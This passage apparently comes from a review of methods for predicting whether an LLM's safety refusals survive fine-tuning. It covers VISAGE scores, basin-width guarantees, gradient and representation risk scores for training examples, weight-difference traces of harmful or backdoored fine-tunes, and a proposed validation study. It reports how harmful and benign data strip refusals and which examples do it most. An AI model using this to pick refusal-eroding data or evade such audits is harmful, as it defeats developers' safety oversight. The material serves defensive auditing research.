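Peng and colleagues checked the VISAGE score against later fine-tuning in only two models. Llama-2-7B-chat scored 85.32 and Vicuna-7B scored 73.26. After fine-tuning on 10, 50 and 100 harmful examples, Llama answered 85.2%, 90.2% and 95.4% of harmful requests, while Vicuna answered 89.2%, 94.0% and 96.7%. The higher-scoring model answered fewer harmful requests each time, but a random ranking of two models would be right half the time, and after 100 examples both models had lost nearly all their refusals. Every run included harmful data, so the results don't show whether VISAGE predicts damage from benign fine-tuning.

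The score also depends on the system prompt, the instructions placed before a conversation. Removing the system prompt lowered one Mistral model's score from 74.11 to 20.78, with no change to the weights.

Chen and colleagues, whose experiments compared random and worst-case directions, also derived a guarantee from the width of the basin. Suppose a model has an average safety score of p when every weight receives random noise with a standard deviation of σ. If fine-tuning moves the weights by a total distance d, the noisy fine-tuned model's average score is at least

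Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − d/σ),

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. The guarantee holds for any fine-tuning data, which no set of trials can match.

In practice, though, the guarantee covers almost no fine-tuning. For Qwen2.5-7B, Chen and colleagues give a σ of 0.003 and a p of at least 0.9. With p = 0.9, the guaranteed score drops to 50% at a distance of 0.0038. Spread evenly over the model's roughly 7.6 billion weights, that distance is 0.00000004 per weight. A single Adam step at a learning rate of 0.00005, the rate Guo and colleagues used in their Qwen runs, can move each weight about a thousand times as far.

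Chen and colleagues also argue that the damage from random noise is an upper limit on the damage from benign fine-tuning. They use "benign" for data similar to the model's original training data, and call fine-tuning on Alpaca "normal". In their test, a 127-million-parameter model pretrained with noisy weights lost less general ability after Alpaca fine-tuning than models trained with SAM or the usual optimiser. But the limit doesn't hold for safety if "benign" also covers data like Alpaca, since Qwen2.5-7B's refusals collapsed after fine-tuning on it.

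Basin width gives the distance at which answers change, which curvature at a single point does not. Chen and colleagues saw basins when they scored finished answers, but measures based on the answers' probabilities changed smoothly.

### Predicting damage from the training data

When the customer's data is available, an auditor can check individual examples for risk. Wang and colleagues compute a risk score for each example, using the danger direction from their drift experiments and a matching safety direction from a copy of the model given extra safety training. They calculate the LoRA update that one gradient step on the example would produce. The score is that update's alignment with the danger direction minus its alignment with the safety direction, summed over the model's weight matrices.

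To test the scores, they ranked the examples in Dolly by risk and fine-tuned Qwen3-8B separately on five groups of 1,000, from the highest ranks to the lowest. Attack success fell in the predicted order: 71.3%, 29.5%, 10.2%, 7.3% and 2.6%. The order was correct in 10 of 12 tests across three models, two data sets and two versions of the danger direction.

The scores also worked on models other than the one that produced them. Across groups chosen with the 8-billion-parameter model, attack success rates ranged from 55.1% down to 7.1% in a 14-billion-parameter Qwen, and from 28.9% down to 2.0% in a 32-billion-parameter one. A service that fine-tunes large models could therefore screen customers' data with a small model.

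A simpler method, which used a reward model to rate the safety of each training example without any gradients from the audited model, separated the riskiest and safest groups by an average of 43.8 points, compared with 49.9 for the gradient scores. It was much worse at ordering the groups in between, getting the full order right in only one of six tests.

The gradient scores also worked best when Wang and colleagues computed them at points in parameter space where safety was especially sensitive. When they computed the scores at a less sensitive point, the group ranked riskiest raised attack success to only 38.4%, compared with 71.3%. Curvature checks at the released model may have the same weakness.

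Two 2026 papers, both called *DataShield*, use the model's internal representations instead of parameter gradients. The earlier paper scores each example by how far it shifts those representations towards compliance, and tests the scores by fine-tuning on the 1,000 highest-ranked and 1,000 lowest-ranked examples. The later paper combines representations from several models so that the same scores can be used for new target models.

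Hsiung and colleagues measured how similar the customer's fine-tuning data is to the safety training data by comparing a model's internal representations of the two. The model they used for this had no safety training. They then safety-trained versions of Llama-2-7B on examples that were similar to the fine-tuning data, dissimilar to it, or randomly chosen. The versions trained on similar examples usually had less durable refusals.

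The largest reported reduction, 10.33 points, comes from Alpaca runs that also mixed safety examples into the fine-tuning data. Harmful answers fell from 27.67% with similar safety data to 17.33% with dissimilar data. Without the added examples, the difference was 5 points. With 1,000 safety examples, the random selection produced the most harmful answers, 56.33%, compared with 48.33% for the similar set. Using all 7,700 safety examples gave 32.33%, lower than any selection of 5,000. The amount of safety data may therefore matter more than its similarity to the customer's data. An outside auditor usually can't measure this similarity because developers rarely publish their safety data.

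### Traces of harmful training in the weights

Some checks, like the Overlap Score of Springer and colleagues, work only on a finished fine-tune. *Harmful SFT Leaves a Continuous Trace in LLM Checkpoint Updates* (Bao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compares the weight change of an unknown fine-tune with those of reference models trained from the same base. Some reference models learned to answer harmful requests, others to refuse them, and others to do ordinary tasks. The score is roughly the share of harmful references in the mixture of reference changes that best reproduces the unknown change.

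In four models with 7 to 8 billion parameters, the score closely followed the share of harmful examples in the training data, with rank correlations from 0.986 to 0.992. It also separated models trained to comply from models trained to refuse the same requests. The length of the weight change separated them much less well, scoring 0.74 compared with 0.99 for the full method, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect separation.

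Across 300 fine-tuned models, the score's rank correlation with attack success was between 0.716 and 0.931, depending on the base model. But some of these models were trained to comply with harmful requests, some to refuse and some to do ordinary tasks. Differences between the three groups could produce a high correlation even if the score didn't predict which ordinary fine-tunes had lost their refusals. A model damaged by harmless data might look much like the ordinary reference models.

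The method also depends on having the right references. For models with a hidden trigger that switches on harmful behaviour, it scored 0.232, worse than chance. Adding references for that kind of training raised the score to 0.721. Bao and colleagues tested only supervised fine-tuning. Their method could help a model-sharing site that can't run every upload, but it can't warn a developer before release.

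### Access and timing

| Check | What the auditor needs | Before the customer fine-tunes? |
|---|---|---|
| Trial fine-tuning | Weights or a fine-tuning service; trial data; harmful requests | Yes |
| Spectrum of the safety loss | Weights, gradients and harmful requests | Yes |
| Curvature along a likely update | Weights, gradients, sample data and harmful requests | Yes |
| Basin width | Weights and harmful requests | Yes |
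| Risk scores for training examples | Weights, gradients, the customer's data and reference fine-tunes | Yes |
| Similarity of safety and fine-tuning data | Both data sets and a model's internal representations | Yes |
| Traces in weight differences | Base weights, the finished fine-tune and reference fine-tunes | No |

Trial fine-tuning is the only one of these checks that an outsider can do without seeing the weights, if the developer sells fine-tuning as a service. Spectra and basin widths are the only checks that need no fine-tuning data. That makes them suited to open-weight releases, where nobody knows how customers will fine-tune the model, but neither has been shown to rank models by durability under benign fine-tuning.

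### The missing validation study

As of December 2026, no published study appears to have measured curvature in many safety-trained models and then ranked them by how well their refusals survived later fine-tuning. *Sharpness-Aware Pretraining Mitigates Catastrophic Forgetting* reports the closest large experiment, which tracked general knowledge in pretrained models and measured curvature along updates that had already happened.

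A suitable study could train 100 versions of one 8-billion-parameter model, varying the amount and type of safety data, the training method and the learning rate. All versions should refuse about equally often before fine-tuning. A smaller group of models with another architecture would show whether a threshold also works there.

The researchers would measure each model and publish their predicted ranking before any fine-tuning. They should use the true Fisher matrix and several measures of curvature. According to *Sharpness-Aware Pretraining Mitigates Catastrophic Forgetting*, one measure isn't enough because SAM with small batches can lower the sum of the eigenvalues, and high learning rates can limit the largest eigenvalue, without lowering curvature in the fine-tuning direction. *How Far Can Sharpness and Complexity Jointly Explain Generalization?* (2026) offers four candidates that adjust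 for the size of the weights: the sum of the eigenvalues, the largest eigenvalue, and a version of each measured over a finite distance.

Next, the researchers would fine-tune every model on four data sets, using both full fine-tuning and LoRA, with three seeds for each combination. That makes 2,400 runs, about a third of the number of configurations in *TamperBench*. They would record attack success and the safety loss at several points, and compare models that had learned the new task equally well. The data sets used to measure directional curvature should differ from those in the final test. Otherwise, the study couldn't show that curvature checks work for data nobody tried.

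The number of models matters more than the number of runs per model. With 20 models, a rank correlation has to exceed about 0.45 to be distinguishable from zero at the 95% level, but with 100 models it only has to exceed about 0.20.

Curvature would also have to predict more than measurements that need less compute. The obvious ones are the average probability of refusal, the variety of the model's refusals, basin width and a 25-step fine-tuning trial. If sharpness predicts durability only because confident models are both flatter and more durable, an auditor can measure confidence directly.

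### Base rates

Even a fairly accurate check can raise many false alarms when brittle models are uncommon. Suppose 20 of 100 models are brittle, and a check flags 80% of the brittle models and 20% of the durable ones. It flags 16 brittle models and 16 durable ones, so half of its 32 alarms are wrong. It passes 68 models, of which 4 are brittle. Nobody has measured the actual error rates for curvature checks.

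The same check gives very different results when the number of brittle models changes:

| Brittle models out of 100 | Flagged | Share of flagged models that are brittle | Passed | Share of passed models that are brittle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 23 | 17% | 77 | 1% |
| 20 | 32 | 50% | 68 | 6% |
| 60 | 56 | 86% | 44 | 27% |
| 100 | 80 | 100% | 20 | 100% |

Which row applies depends on the fine-tuning the auditor has in mind. Refusal weakened by at least 10 points in 61% of Cao and colleagues' benign runs, but these were repeated fine-tunes of a few models, so they give only a rough idea of how many models are brittle. All 21 models were brittle against the attackers that Hossain and colleagues simulated, so passing any model would have been a mistake.

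If 20 of the 100 models were brittle, an auditor could use the check as a filter and run trials only on the 32 models it flagged. Each set of 30 short trials takes 21,000 example gradients, so skipping 68 sets would save about 1.4 million. Lanczos runs on all 100 models would take 10 million, about seven times as many as the filter would save. Measuring curvature along the gradients of five data sets would take only about 150,000 for all 100 models. If that check were as accurate as the hypothetical one, it would save most of the compute, but four brittle models would be released without a trial.
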